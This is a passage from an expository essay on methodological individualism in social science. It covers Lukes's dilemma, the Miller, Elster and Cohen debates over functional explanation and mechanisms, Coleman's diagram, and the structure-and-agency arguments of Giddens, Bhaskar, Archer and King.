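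| Institutional | Cashing cheques, saluting, voting | A majority in two districts voted Red |

The physical explanation doesn't distinguish a vote from the same mark on a questionnaire. Lukes's own example is the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who classified political attitudes with questionnaires and hoped to explain them by changes in the nervous system. Eysenck admitted that the problems also had a historical and economic context. To leave that context out permanently, he would have had to explain it by the nervous system too, or show that it made no difference to people's attitudes. Lukes says nobody has given "the slightest clue" how to do either.

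Psychological predicates have a similar problem. Frustrated people might riot, drink or emigrate, so frustration alone doesn't explain why they voted. Lukes points out that Freud himself saw how society channels people's drives as a crucial part of explaining what they do.

The generally social predicates are more promising, because respect for a neighbour may well explain a vote. The sociologist George Homans favoured such explanations and argued that people behave in much the same way in face-to-face groups everywhere, however much their institutions differ. Lukes replies that we still have to explain the differences between institutions. In the election example, if the country gave out seats in proportion to the total vote, the same 300 ballots would give the Blues two seats and the Reds one. We therefore could not work out which party won from even a full account of who respected whom.

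Only the institutional predicates are enough to explain the result. But "voted Red in the first district" presupposes an election, a party and a district, so the explanation still relies on social facts. Lukes says they have merely been "swept under the carpet". He calls a rule that lets us mention the bank teller but not the bank "a futile linguistic purism".

Lukes does not prove that the first three versions are false. He allows that explanations with generally social predicates may be valid and useful, but objects that nobody has given a reason why all explanations must be like that. His argument about institutional predicates also has a gap, because a description can presuppose something that plays no part in the explanation. "The postman slipped on the ice" presupposes a postal service, but the postal service doesn't explain the fall. Lukes needs cases where the institution makes a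 difference to the outcome, as in the election, where a different counting rule would have produced a different government.

### Did individualists ban social words?

One reply is that Watkins never told anyone to avoid words like "bank". His definition includes people's situations and their relations to one another. Lukes noticed this and wondered why Watkins and Popper still called their view individualism, since we can often describe a situation without mentioning any individual.

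Miller gave the best answer in 1978. He argued that the doctrine restricts explanations, not vocabulary, and that it does rule some explanations out. As he restates it, every large-scale social phenomenon must have a rock-bottom explanation that attributes it *solely* to people's beliefs and dispositions and the situations they respond to, where "dispositions" means their own reasons for acting. This version lets us talk about elections and banks, and a reasonable person could believe it.

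Miller nevertheless rejected it, partly because of cases such as the grocer's customer. He also drew on the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's study of the Azande, a people of southern Sudan, who believed that a male witch passes witchcraft on to all his sons. It follows that if one man is a witch, so are all his relatives in the male line, but the Azande suspected only his immediate family. Miller adopted Evans-Pritchard's explanation that otherwise nearly everybody would soon count as a witch, and accusations would no longer restrain people who tried to get much richer than their neighbours. This can hardly have been the Azande's own reason, because people who saw witchcraft as a social policy would stop believing in it. The example is weaker than Miller suggested, though, because the usefulness of a pattern of belief to a village doesn't explain how the villagers came to have it.

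Watkins defended his restriction by arguing that any social tendency would change if the people involved wanted to change it and knew how. Miller replies that this would not show that their reasons explain the tendency. For example, a theatre crowd that flees a fire would have stayed if people had believed the flames were part of the show, yet Watkins himself held that such a panic bypasses people's reasons.

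In his most general argument, Miller accepts that individuals' actions cause every social phenomenon but holds that they don't always explain it. When something would have happened anyway, he thinks social scientists want to know why, and they can't learn that from the particular actions that brought it about. In March 1848, for example, two shots at a crowd in Berlin set off rumours and then street fighting. The historian Eduard Meyer called it irrelevant who fired them, because tensions were so high that any accident would have started the fighting. Weber, the supposed model individualist, endorsed this reasoning. A jury trying the agitators, though, could reasonably take more interest in the shots.

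Miller applies the same argument to the change from carbon steel to stainless steel in knives. Stainless steel became much cheaper in the 1920s and keeps its edge better. One could list when each executive decided to switch, but if they had been too stupid to switch, others would have replaced them or driven their firms out of the market.

This is a good argument against explaining the change by a list of dates. But Watkins allowed individuals to be anonymous, so he could say that *any* executive who wanted profits and faced these prices and competitors had a reason to switch. That explanation also covers the executives who would have taken over. Miller concedes that such an explanation would satisfy the individualist. He denies only that we can know in advance that there will always be one.

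Miller also considers a looser individualism, which allows explanations to cite any beliefs, desires and attitudes, whether or not they are people's reasons for acting. Many social scientists prefer this version, but he finds that it excludes no theory they currently hold. So he rejects Lukes's dilemma for Watkins's version but accepts that the looser one is trivial.

### What Lukes now concedes

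In *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*, Bulle and Di Iorio interview Lukes and accuse him of attributing to individualists a "linguistic exclusivism" they never held. Menger and Weber used social concepts constantly, and the individuals they described were typical people in particular social settings. Bulle and Di Iorio blame logical positivism for the misreading, and say that individualists opposed treating people as puppets of social wholes and historical laws.

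In reply, Lukes concedes that neither Menger nor Weber was committed to the linguistic doctrine. In 2006 he had already limited his old objection to one of three variants of individualism. The second, reducing laws about social wholes to laws about individuals, seemed impossible to him. He found the third much more defensible. It requires microfoundations, accounts of the individual-level processes behind large-scale social facts, and he associated it with Elster and the French sociologist Raymond Boudon. When Bulle and Di Iorio object that both men saw themselves as continuing the older tradition, he says he would not insist on the distinction.

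Lukes does keep one criticism, which comes from Durkheim. He says that Mises, Hayek and Popper recognized that social structures emerge from what people do, but largely missed how those structures influence people in turn. Moral norms, for example, feel external and binding to those who live under them. He adds that such social facts do not exist independently of individuals but "exist within them and act upon them".

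These concessions concern who held the linguistic doctrine, so the dilemma still applies to anyone who does hold it. Some individualists have at least written as if they did. In a 1985 passage that Ylikoski quotes, Elster wrote that social phenomena are in principle explicable in ways that "only involve individuals" and their properties, goals, beliefs and actions.

### Elster's "trivially true"

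Four years later, Elster (1989) called methodological individualism "trivially true" in *Desires and Opportunities*, a chapter of his textbook *Nuts and Bolts for the Social Sciences*. He defines it as the view that individual action is the elementary unit of social life, and that to explain institutions and social change is to show how they result from the actions and interactions of individuals. The first part is close to Lukes's truism. The second is a claim about what counts as an explanation, and it isn't trivial, because someone can explain the Red victory by the counting rule without describing how any individual came to act.

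Elster might answer that the counting rule is part of the voters' and officials' circumstances. His scheme for explaining actions has room for it. In the first filter, physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints limit a person to a set of possible actions. A second filter, such as rational choice or a social norm, determines which of these the person carries out. But an explanation that relies on legal constraints relies on social facts, and few holists would object to such an explanation.

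Elster draws stronger conclusions elsewhere. In *Social Institutions*, a later chapter of the same book, he writes that an institution seems to act and choose like a large individual but is also made up of individuals, and that the second aspect is "the more fundamental". In 2007, again as Ylikoski quotes him, he wrote that explanations should in principle refer only to individuals and their actions, and that talk of firms or nations is either harmless shorthand or a second-best approach used when data or detailed theories are lacking. None of this follows from the trivial version. The fact that people's actions produce every election result doesn't imply that explaining a result by the electoral system is second best. Elster needs a separate argument for that, and his demand for mechanisms is meant to supply one.

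The economist Nicolai Foss had borrowed Elster's phrase and thought Hodgson's attacks on the doctrine were bizarre. But in *Geoff Hodgson on Methodological Individualism* (2007), Foss granted that Hodgson's new article gave serious reasons to find the doctrine problematic.

### Individuals and the relations between them

Hodgson asks whether individualists want to explain social phenomena in terms of individuals alone, or in terms of individuals plus the relations between them. He argues that nobody has ever explained social phenomena in terms of individuals alone. He calls this claim a "folk theorem" because he has no formal proof of it, and says that one counterexample would refute it.

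Udehn had proposed two counterexamples, the theory of the social contract and general equilibrium theory, which explains all the prices in an economy together. Hodgson disagrees, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that a price system is already social. People who trade have to communicate, and they exchange property that some system of rules protects. People who make a contract need a language and some way to enforce the contract. Models that derive institutions from games between rational players have the same problem, because a game has rules before anyone plays it. An earlier game could explain those rules, but it would have rules too. Hodgson concludes that neither individuals nor institutions come first.

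Hodgson thinks the remaining version, which explains social phenomena by individuals and the relations between them, is correct but misnamed. Social theorists usually define a social structure as a set of relations between people. Being prime minister, for instance, means standing in certain relations to other people, whoever holds the office. So this version explains by individuals and social structures, and one could just as well call it "methodological institutionalism".

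Lukes's argument works very well against the version of the doctrine that explains by individuals alone, but the version that also admits relations between them excludes more than he acknowledges. In *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, Levine, Sober and Wright distinguish two questions. The first is whether relations between individuals can explain anything. The second is whether the properties of large social entities, such as inflation rates or income distributions, can explain anything in a way that cannot be reduced to individuals. Atomists, in their sense, answer no to both. Methodological individualists accept explanations by relations between individuals but reject irreducible explanations by larger entities, and anti-reductionists accept both. Someone who explains a vote by the relation between a tenant and a landlord can therefore still deny that the distribution of land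 explains it in a way that no account of tenants and landlords could replace.

Levine and colleagues also see some merit in atomism. An atomist could claim that the landlord's power matters only through what each person separately believes and wants. On this view, the tenant votes as the landlord wishes because the tenant expects to lose the farm otherwise. This may explain the vote, but if the tenant votes the other way, what happens next depends on whether the landlord really can evict, and the two people's beliefs alone don't determine that.

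### Versions that avoid the dilemma

Lukes's dilemma applies to any version of methodological individualism that sorts explanations by which predicates of individuals they contain. Elster's idea that talk of firms and nations is shorthand for talk of individuals doesn't avoid the dilemma, because we can ask what the full explanation is allowed to mention. If it can mention voting and employment contracts, it still contains social facts. If it can't mention them, nobody knows how to write it.

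Miller's restatement escapes Lukes's objection because it restricts explanations to people's reasons, whatever words we use for them. That is a substantive claim, and it may be false. Agassi's thesis that only individuals have aims also escapes, since it lets explanations include institutions but not attribute aims to them. But his thesis is stricter than much individualist practice. Ylikoski observes that the players in game-theoretic models are often firms or states, and that individualists don't object to this.

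Individualists can also give up the idea of individuals as they were before society. On Understanding Society, Little suggests that they should try to reduce the "big-social to the small-social", and not to anything non-social. They could then explain a national swing by what happens in workplaces and families, where people already have social roles. This is close to the position Levine, Sober and Wright describe, and it is not trivial, because it denies that large-scale facts ever explain anything irreducibly.

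The weakest version of the doctrine meant to avoid the dilemma allows social facts to explain things as long as they have satisfactory microfoundations. On this version, we can cite the counting rule because we can say how officials apply it. Ylikoski expects individualists to answer the charge of triviality by pointing out that much social theory invokes structures, mentalities or discourses without showing how they relate to what people do. But he thinks methodological individualism is probably too imprecise to help much against such obscurity. Self-described anti-individualists can also accept the demand for microfoundations. Levine and colleagues, for example, reject methodological individualism but consider the search for microfoundations timely and important.

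## Elster and Coleman's demand for mechanisms

Elster first demanded microfoundations from his fellow Marxists. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), he argued that they had relied too much on functional explanation and ignored game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Levine and colleagues found it ironic that anyone would try to rescue Marx with a method that Hayek and Popper had promoted as an alternative to Marxism.

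### Goals that belong to nobody

A functional explanation cites something's useful effects to explain why it exists or persists. For example, Marx thought the state served the interests of the ruling class, and Durkheim thought the division of labour existed to promote solidarity. According to *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, the purposes in such explanations generally belong to a society or a group and not to any individual.

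A functional explanation explains behavior by its effects, even though these come later. In an essay in Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986), Elster argued that such an explanation has to be about a repeated pattern rather than a single event. The effects of what people do today may lead them, or others, to do the same tomorrow. In biology, natural selection provides this feedback, because animals with a useful trait leave more offspring. Elster accepted functional explanations in social science too, if they came with an account of the feedback. He complained that Marxists usually pointed to a benefit without giving such an account.

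Elster argued that Marx's habit of explaining history by its goal came from Hegel. In the London Review of Books essay *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, he wrote that both Hegel and Marx saw history as a process with a "goal but no subject". A goal can explain what happens if somebody has it and acts on it, but Marx did not say who was aiming at communism while feudal lords and merchants brought it closer.

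The same problem appears in smaller claims. In a letter of 1870, Marx described how English workers despised Irish workers, and said that this division kept the English working class powerless. Capitalists benefited from the division, but they may not have caused it. Elster thought it more likely that English workers, who were themselves dominated, felt better for having somebody to look down on. He also claimed, without giving evidence, that ruling classes can exploit prejudices but not create them. Marx had at least named some people who might have kept the prejudice alive, such as newspaper editors and preachers.

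Even when a practice is reliably connected with certain benefits, those benefits may not explain why it exists. Elster takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that subjects in the ancient world accepted their position because resignation made it easier to bear. Their resignation was useful to their rulers, and it occurred where it was most useful, in very unequal societies. But inequality produced both the resignation and its usefulness, so the benefit to the rulers did not explain why their subjects were resigned.

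Functional claims are also hard to refute if their defenders can choose the period over which to count the benefits. They can say that a law serves employers' interests even when it hurts employers now, because it may benefit them in the long run.

### Cohen's reply

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in a 1978 book on Marx's theory of history. His reply to Elster appeared directly after Elster's article in the July 1982 issue of *Theory and Society*. Cohen's main argument is that we can know that a thing's effects explain why it exists before we know how they explain it.

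Suppose factories grow in just those industries where larger factories would produce more cheaply. We can then reasonably think that they grow because size lowers costs, without knowing whether managers planned the expansion for that reason or some firms expanded for prestige and competition ruined the others. Similarly, a person who has never heard of oxygen can be sure that a match lit because somebody struck it.

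Cohen's version also avoids explaining a cause by its later effect. Before any factory grew, it was already true of the industry that larger factories *would* be cheaper, and this earlier fact explains the growth.

Cohen agreed with Elster that the benefits of a practice do not, by themselves, show why it exists. He imagined a prophet who visits ten communities, each of which will fall apart without a religion. One community converts because its members like the prophet's looks, and the other nine fall apart. The surviving community needed a religion, but that need does not explain why it adopted one.

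By 1986 Elster had conceded that Cohen's position was hard to fault in principle, but he still had practical objections. Showing that a practice occurs whenever it would be beneficial requires many cases, and Marxists often have very few. On Cohen's reading, Marx held that capitalism arose because it suited the further development of technology, but Elster could find only one instance of this supposed law, the rise of capitalism itself. He also asked how anyone could determine when capitalism became the best arrangement for technical progress, or when it would stop being so. In his introduction to the volume, Roemer says that the two men agreed that historical change works through the rational behaviour of individuals, and disagreed only about whether one must understand the mechanism before counting an event as explained.

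Cohen is right about the factories, because an economist can compare many industries. Elster has the better argument about the rise of capitalism, where comparison cannot supply the evidence and a detailed account of who did what would have to. But such an account doesn't have to explain the outcome by anyone's aims. If competition eliminates small factories, for example, it doesn't matter why the surviving firms expanded.

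### Who benefits from unemployment?

Marx thought that unemployment helps capitalists by holding wages down. A functionalist who concludes that unemployment persists *because* it helps them still has to show how the benefit sustains it. Suppose there are 100 identical firms, and each earns a profit of 100 if none hires extra workers. A firm that hires extra workers gains 20 from the additional output, but its hiring also makes labour scarcer and raises wages, which costs every firm, including itself, 0.5. The table shows one firm's profit.

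| | The other 99 firms hold back | The other 99 firms hire |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm holds back** | 100 | 50.5 |
| **This firm hires** | 119.5 | 70 |

Each firm earns 19.5 more by hiring, whatever the others do. So all of them hire and each earns 70, although each would have earned 100 if none had hired. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Unemployment is worth 30 to each capitalist, but the table shows that this benefit gives no single firm a reason to keep anyone unemployed. If unemployment persists, something other than its benefit to capitalists as a class must explain it. Firms may be unable to sell more goods, an employers' association may punish members who hire too freely, or a government may be restraining demand. Historians can look for evidence of each, such as the association's records of fines.

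Whether the class benefit matters also depends on who can act on it. If one company owned all 100 firms, hiring in every firm would gain it 20 per firm and cost it 50 per firm, so it would not hire. The class benefit could therefore fully explain a monopolist's behaviour, even though it explains nothing about how 100 competitors behave.

Elster discussed a related case, the tendency of inventions to save labour when wages rise. Some Marxists explained this by the interest of capital in keeping wages low. Elster replied that capital is "not a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move". He was equally critical of economists' usual explanation, that each firm looks for labour-saving inventions because labour has become expensive. The economist W. E. G. Salter had pointed out that a firm in this position will first replace workers with machines it already knows how to use. After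 that, it wants inventions that cut costs, but has no special reason to prefer those that save labour. So an explanation can refer to individual firms throughout and still not identify a reason for them to act as described.

Marx was often good at this kind of analysis himself. Elster credits him with noticing, before John Maynard Keynes, that each employer wants low wages for his own workers but high wages for other firms' workers, because they are his customers. In the London Review of Books essay, Elster says that part of Marx's most valuable contribution to method was the contrast between what is rational for each and what is rational for all.

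### Individual action without rational choice theory

In the unemployment example, firms calculate their profits and choose accordingly. Rational choice theory generalizes this by assuming that people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, given what they believe. Many of those who demanded microfoundations in the 1980s expected rational choice theory to provide them, but one can demand microfoundations without accepting that theory.

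Elster's discussion of trade unions makes the difference clear. A worker benefits from higher wages whether or not he joined the strike that won them, so it is puzzling that unions ever formed. Elster considers three explanations:

- Workers were selfish and rational, but they dealt with each other repeatedly, and anyone who let the others down could expect them to retaliate.
- Workers came to care about each other, and were willing to strike as long as others did.
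- Workers were not fully rational. Some may have felt that by joining they could somehow make others like them join too, much as some Calvinists treated a sign of salvation as if it were a means to it.

Elster recommends trying these three explanations in order, and giving up the assumption of rationality only as a last resort. He doubts that the solidarity of the early working class was only long-term self-interest, and suggests checking whether workers still stand by each other when they know that their dealings are about to end. If they do, fear of retaliation cannot be the reason. All three explanations are about individual action, but the last one abandons rational choice.

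The economist Gary Becker was much more committed to the theory, and applied it to families, crime and addiction. In an interview that Van Bouwel quotes, Becker says that he starts by assuming that behaviour is rational and seldom finds decisive evidence against this, partly because "rationality can be pretty flexible" and the data are limited. That is a reason to distrust the assumption, since a theory that can accommodate almost any behaviour explains little, but one can distrust it and still ask who did what. Understanding Society likewise says there is no reason to tie the plausible core of individualism to one theory of action.

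Theorists can also use rational choice theory without explaining anything in terms of individuals. Elster himself proposed modelling modern capitalism as a game between organized labour, organized business and the state. Unlike "capital", these have leaders and procedures for making decisions. But Elster also warned that the decisions of a union or a firm may result from internal bargaining that is not rational, so by his own standard his three players need microfoundations too.

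### Coleman's diagram

In a 1986 article, James Coleman drew the diagram that sociologists now use to explain microfoundations. People call it Coleman's boat, or sometimes his bathtub, because of its shape. His example was Weber's thesis that Protestantism helped bring about modern capitalism.

| | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Society** | Protestant religious doctrine | Capitalist economic system |
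| **Individuals** | The values of believers | Their approach to work and money |

Coleman wanted sociologists to get from Protestantism to capitalism by going down, across and up again, rather than by drawing an arrow along the top row, which he called methodological holism. The first step leads from the doctrine to the values of individual believers, who might come to see hard work as a duty and luxury as a sin. More generally, this step is how a social situation shapes people's beliefs, desires and opportunities. In the second step, people act on these, for instance by working long hours and reinvesting what they earn. In the third, their actions combine into a new kind of economy.

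Coleman thought the third step was the hardest to understand. A large number of people could become thrifty and still remain peasants. A capitalist economy also requires workers for hire, customers and investors, so the explanation has to show how the believers' behaviour brought these together. In the example of the 100 firms, too, it is easy to see why each firm hires, but the way their decisions combine is surprising.

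The first step already cites a social fact, since a religious doctrine belongs to a church or a culture. Coleman saw no problem with this, writing that his individualism was "fully compatible" with the constraints that social structure places on action. Replacing "Protestant doctrine" with what particular preachers said would only start the regress that Popper used against Mill, since the preachers already belonged to a church. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, individualists who ask for microfoundations accept explanations of individual behaviour by social facts and object only to explanations that go from one social fact to another without mentioning people.

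### Replace, accompany or merely exist?

Sociologists and philosophers disagree about how to treat the arrow along the top of the diagram, both when the lower path is known and when it is not.

The sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg want the lower path to replace the upper one. In passages from the 1990s that Van Bouwel quotes, they say that there are no mechanisms at the level of society, and that every large-scale change consists of the three steps down, across and up. In their view, an explanation may still mention Protestantism, but it must include what individuals did and why. Van Bouwel suspects that this view rests on an ontological belief that only individuals cause anything in society. If so, they need a separate argument that social facts are not causes, because a diagram can't establish this.

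Daniel Little originally held the more moderate view that a social-level explanation must be accompanied by its mechanism. On this view, one may say that Protestantism contributed to capitalism if one also explains how. In 1994 he wrote that a supposed explanation whose individual-level mechanisms are entirely unknown "is no explanation at all". Others who hold this view say only that such an explanation is incomplete.

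Little later relaxed the requirement. In the interview *Methodological Individualism and Methodological Localism* (Little, Bulle and Di Iorio), he says that it was too strict, did not fit many convincing works of sociology and history, and ruled out in advance the possibility that organizations have stable causal powers of their own. He now asks only that researchers be confident that a mechanism exists. For example, if we have good evidence that a certain way of organizing tax collection leads to corruption, we can use this to explain something else without describing the tax collectors' motives.

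Little's favourite example is Kathleen Thelen's study of how Britain and Germany train skilled workers. Thelen uses features of each country's political institutions to explain why its training institutions lasted. Little finds it fairly easy to sketch how this worked through employers, workers and politicians, but Thelen's project did not include such an account, and he does not think its absence weakens her explanation.

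Little says that his relaxed requirement is equivalent to ontological individualism. If so, the requirement is no longer a rule about explanation, and most holists can accept it. But he also says that we need some idea of how a mechanism might work to be confident that it exists. This goes beyond ontological individualism, because someone can believe that all institutions consist of people without having any idea how parliaments affect apprenticeships.

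Bulle and Di Iorio reply that individualists never required more than this. They quote Coleman, who wrote in 1990 that an explanation need not always go down to individuals and is satisfactory if it is useful for the intended kind of intervention. So Coleman was more lenient than Hedström and Swedberg, who adopted his diagram. Little worries that on such a generous reading, almost any well-supported sociology would count as individualist.

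### Do mechanisms have to be individual?

Holists point out that even if every good explanation needs a mechanism, the mechanism might consist of smaller social units. For example, a depression might lead to war by splitting the governing coalition and bringing a nationalist party to power. This mechanism connects two social facts through coalitions and parties, without mentioning individuals. Elster and Hedström would want to know why the coalition split, and would expect the answer to be about politicians and voters. That is a good question, but the demand for a mechanism doesn't by itself require us to keep asking until we reach individuals.

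The demand for mechanisms does not require us to stop at individuals either, since people's decisions have mechanisms of their own in the brain. Watkins had answered this problem by calling human dispositions a natural stopping-place. When critics complained that rational choice theory takes people's desires as given, Elster instead replied that explaining behaviour by desires is worthwhile even if the desires remain unexplained, because wanting a deeper explanation is no reason to give up a less deep one. This is sensible, but a holist can defend explaining crime by unemployment in the same way.

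The philosopher Harold Kincaid argues that we often accept explanations without mechanisms. For example, we accept that a ball broke a window without asking about the structure of glass. Elster can reply that we have seen many windows break, whereas claims about whole societies often rest on a handful of cases in which something else may have been the cause. He argued that filling in the steps between cause and effect reduces the risk of mistaking a correlation for a cause. This is the best reason to look for mechanisms, and it is stronger when the other evidence is weaker. But it does not justify requiring a mechanism in every explanation, a rule like the one many macroeconomists later adopted for their models.

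Van Bouwel argues that some explanations are complete without a mechanism. His example is why revolution broke out in France in 1789 and not in 1750. Following the sociologist Theda Skocpol, he answers that the French state was economically weak in 1789, after the expense of the American War of Independence and growing competition with England, but had not been weak in this way in 1750. He thinks that describing how this weakness changed particular people's beliefs and actions would not improve the answer. It might even mislead by suggesting that the revolution depended on those people, when others could have played their part. This possibility is related to what philosophers call multiple realization.

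An individualist can object that France in 1789 differed from France in 1750 in countless ways, so we need a reason to pick out the state's finances. A mechanism provides one. The crown needed money, so Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, which had not met since 1614 and whose members soon defied him. Van Bouwel accepts that mechanisms can help justify a causal claim in this way. But evidence for an explanation does not have to be part of it. The king's summons helps show that the state's weakness mattered, but the answer to "why 1789 and not 1750?" can still be that the state was weak. Someone who asks why this weakness led to a revolution, and not just to higher taxes or a default, is asking a different question, and the answer to that question includes the summons and what the deputies did next.

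## Structuration, critical realism and emergence

The deputies of 1789 changed the French state, but they had grown up under it and met in an assembly whose form was centuries old. More generally, people make social structures, yet each person finds them already in place. Sociologists call this the problem of structure and agency. Structure covers the institutions, rules and relations within which people act, and agency is their capacity to act and make a difference. Marx wrote that people make their own history, but not in circumstances of their own choosing, and hardly anyone in this debate denies it. Coleman's diagram has arrows from society to individuals and back, but it doesn't specify what kind of thing society is.

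### Giddens on structure and language

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens thought that two groups of his colleagues had opposite faults. Those who followed Weber's interest in meaning were "strong on action, but weak on structure", Giddens (1993) wrote in *New Rules of Sociological Method*, first published in 1976. He thought functionalists had the reverse problem, because they treated people as if larger forces controlled them.

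In *The concept of structure*, Giddens (1986) says that most sociologists picture structure as something like the girders of a building, which stand whether or not anyone is inside and limit where people can go. In his own theory of structuration, structure consists of rules and resources. It exists only in the practices in which people use them and, between uses, as traces in memory.

Giddens's main example is language. Someone who says "the train is late" relies on unstated knowledge of grammar and vocabulary, and so does anyone who understands the sentence. The rules of English make the remark possible, so they enable people as well as constraining them. The remark also helps to keep English in existence, although the speaker only meant to complain about the train. He called this the duality of structure, meaning that structure is both the medium of what people do and its outcome. Structure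 can change as people reproduce it, just as words change their meanings as people use them.

Giddens used "rule" to mean knowing how to go on, which does not require being able to state the rule. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), he borrowed an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19 and continues with 29 and 41 has grasped the rule, even if they cannot state the formula n² + n − 1. People likewise take turns in conversation without needing to be able to state the rules they follow. Resources are whatever gives people power over events and over each other, and Giddens thought that even people in very dependent positions have some.

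He denied that society is like a language in general. English speakers share nearly the same rules, but a society contains groups with different rules and very unequal resources. The example also understates how severely structure often constrains people. A speaker can try out a new word with little risk, but a tenant who pays less than the agreed rent may lose the flat.

The sociologist Nicos Mouzelis objected that people often step back from rules to study or change them, and that a meeting of heads of state differs from a chat in the street because it can affect millions. Giddens answered that reformers also draw on rules and resources while they reform, and agreed that a few powerful people can have very wide effects. He added that the duality of structure by itself "accounts for" nothing, and explains something only when we apply it to a real historical situation. So his central thesis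 is about what structure is, and leaves open whether a particular strike is best explained by the workers' beliefs or by the state of the labour market.

### Bhaskar on what people inherit

The philosopher Roy Bhaskar founded critical realism, the view that sciences, including social science, try to discover real structures that produce the events we observe. He applied it to society in a chapter of *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979). Ehrbar reprints the chapter in *Annotations to Bhaskar's Possibility of Naturalism*.

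Bhaskar began with three views of how people and society are related. In the first, which he associated with Weber, individuals make society through their meaningful actions. In the second, Durkheim's, society stands outside individuals and coerces them. In the third, from the sociologist Peter Berger, society forms the individuals who create it, in a continuous loop. Bhaskar thought that Berger had combined the faults of the other two, because the loop treats people and society as two phases of one process when they are very different kinds of thing. Intentions, for example, are a property of people and not of changes in a social structure.

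Bhaskar's own account starts from Durkheim's remark that believers find their church's practices ready-made at birth. If something social always exists already, people never create society. They can only reproduce or transform it, just as a sculptor needs stone and tools before she can make anything. They usually reproduce it without meaning to. Couples do not marry to preserve the nuclear family, and a refuse collector may work for the wages rather than for public health.

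Bhaskar's view is closer to Giddens's than their followers sometimes suggest. Like Bhaskar, Giddens wrote that people continually recreate social practices rather than bring them into being, and Bhaskar himself used Giddens's phrase "duality of structure". But Bhaskar said more about what the structures are. He thought they consist mainly of relations between positions, such as those between teacher and student or between a member of parliament and a constituent. These relations remain as individuals move in and out of the positions.

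Bhaskar also argued that social structures are real because they have effects, which is how physicists justify belief in magnetic fields. Nobody can see a field, but iron filings would not move as they do without one. Likewise, he argued, people would not make certain sounds or movements without society. He accepted that the comparison has limits. A magnetic field can exist without iron filings, but a social structure exists only through the activities it governs, and it depends on people's ideas of what they are doing. He also agreed with individualists that nothing happens in history except through what people do.

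The test shows that something besides the lone individual makes a difference, but Watkins could still say that it is mostly other people and their habits. The fact that society is older than each of its members doesn't refute individualism either, since Popper used it against Mill and remained an individualist.

### Archer's objection and her cycle

The British sociologist Margaret Archer used Bhaskar's realism to criticize Giddens. She thought that most theorists "conflate" structure and agency, and her *Curriculum Vitae* lists three ways of doing it. Functionalists and structuralist Marxists conflate downwards, by treating people as products of society. Rational choice theorists conflate upwards, by treating society as a product of individuals. She accuses Giddens of "central conflation", because he makes each so much a part of the other that they cannot be told apart. According to the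 review *Structure, Agency and the Internal Conversation*, her main complaint is that nobody can then investigate how the two affect each other.

Archer separated structure and action by time. Dyke (2014), in *Towards a Sociology of Learning*, quotes the two propositions behind Archer's 1982 argument: a structure comes before the actions that transform it, and the transformed structure comes after them. This gives a cycle with three phases.

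1. **Conditioning.** Structures that earlier people left behind give the living different opportunities and interests.
2. **Interaction.** People pursue what they care about, and they bargain, cooperate and fight.
3. **Elaboration.** The structure that results may be one that nobody wanted, and it conditions the next round.

Archer called the cycle morphogenesis when the structure changes and morphostasis when it stays the same. She took the first term from the systems theorist Walter Buckley. Conditioning does not determine what people do, because they think about their circumstances in light of their own concerns, and two people in the same position may decide differently. She developed the full theory in *Realist Social Theory* (Archer 1995), which she presented as a direct challenge to Giddens.

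Her best-known illustration is a literacy campaign in Cuba. In Dyke's version, every literate person teaches one other person each year, and the aim is 95 percent literacy. The table shows the results for three starting points. The figures are illustrative, not Cuban statistics.

| | Start at 5% | Start at 15% | Start at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| After 2 years | 20% | 60% | Target reached |
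| After 3 years | 40% | Target reached | |
| After 4 years | 80% | | |
| After 5 years | Target reached | | |

Teachers work equally hard in all three populations, but one population needs five years and another needs two. The people in the campaign do not choose their starting point, which depends on the schools that earlier generations built or failed to build. The campaign then changes the starting point for the next generation, which completes the cycle.

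The example makes a good case for paying attention to when things happened. It is less clearly an objection to Giddens, who called it "perfectly obvious" that people face an environment that is objective from where they stand. His theory can also account for the fact that only 5 percent can read, because the ability to read is a memory trace. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since Giddens would have described the literacy rate as a feature of a social *system* and kept the word "structure" for rules and resources.

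The remaining disagreement is about how separate structures and actors are. *Morphogenesis in Complex Adaptive Sociocultural Systems* (2026) accepts that sociologists sometimes need to distinguish the two in analysis, and notes that Giddens occasionally does so too. But it argues that Archer in practice treats them as more substantially distinct than is justified, and that Buckley's original theory avoids both her mistake and Giddens's. Piiroinen (2014), in *For "Central Conflation"*, goes further and defends the position Archer attacked, arguing that individuals and society depend on each other.

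### King's objection

The sociologist Anthony King thought Archer's structures were just other people. According to the reading notes in To Prove Nothing's *King* (2008), his 1999 article *Against Structure* finds her idea of an "autonomous" social structure contradictory and tries to rehabilitate the interpretive tradition she had dismissed.

King argues that Archer reaches her conclusion by looking at society through the eyes of a single individual. To any one person, society looks independent, because it was there before her and she meets resistance when she breaks its rules. But if we consider everybody, including the dead, King argues, nothing is left over that could be the structure. What constrains each person is what others do now and what others did earlier. In the literacy example, few people can read today because past governments neglected schools.

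In a 2004 passage quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Where do you go beyond structure and agency* (2013), King writes that "agency is not the property of the individual" and arises in social relations between people, so his view is not a return to atomism. He accuses believers in structure of imagining isolated individuals, finding ordinary human relations insufficient, and therefore needing a distant "structure" to confront those individuals.

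The arithmetic of the literacy campaign favours King. Any individualist could have drawn up the table, since we can fill it in knowing only how many people can read and how many each of them teaches in a year.

Archer replied in 2000 that past people's actions explain where a structure came from, but the dead no longer act, so they can't constrain the living. She argued that the constraint comes from what they left behind, which may last even if nobody alive made it or wants it.

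Government debt is a useful test. A new finance minister may owe interest on loans that people now dead agreed to, and may wish they hadn't. Archer is right that the minister's problem is the debt, not the people who agreed to it. King could answer, also rightly, that the debt binds only because living creditors, judges and officials treat it as binding, and that it would disappear if they all stopped. But none of them can end it alone, and each goes along with it partly because the others do. The minister is constrained by a set of relations among living people, together with some records. Archer's reply shows that the living did not choose this arrangement, but not that it is anything more than people, things and the relations between them.

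### Powers of organized groups

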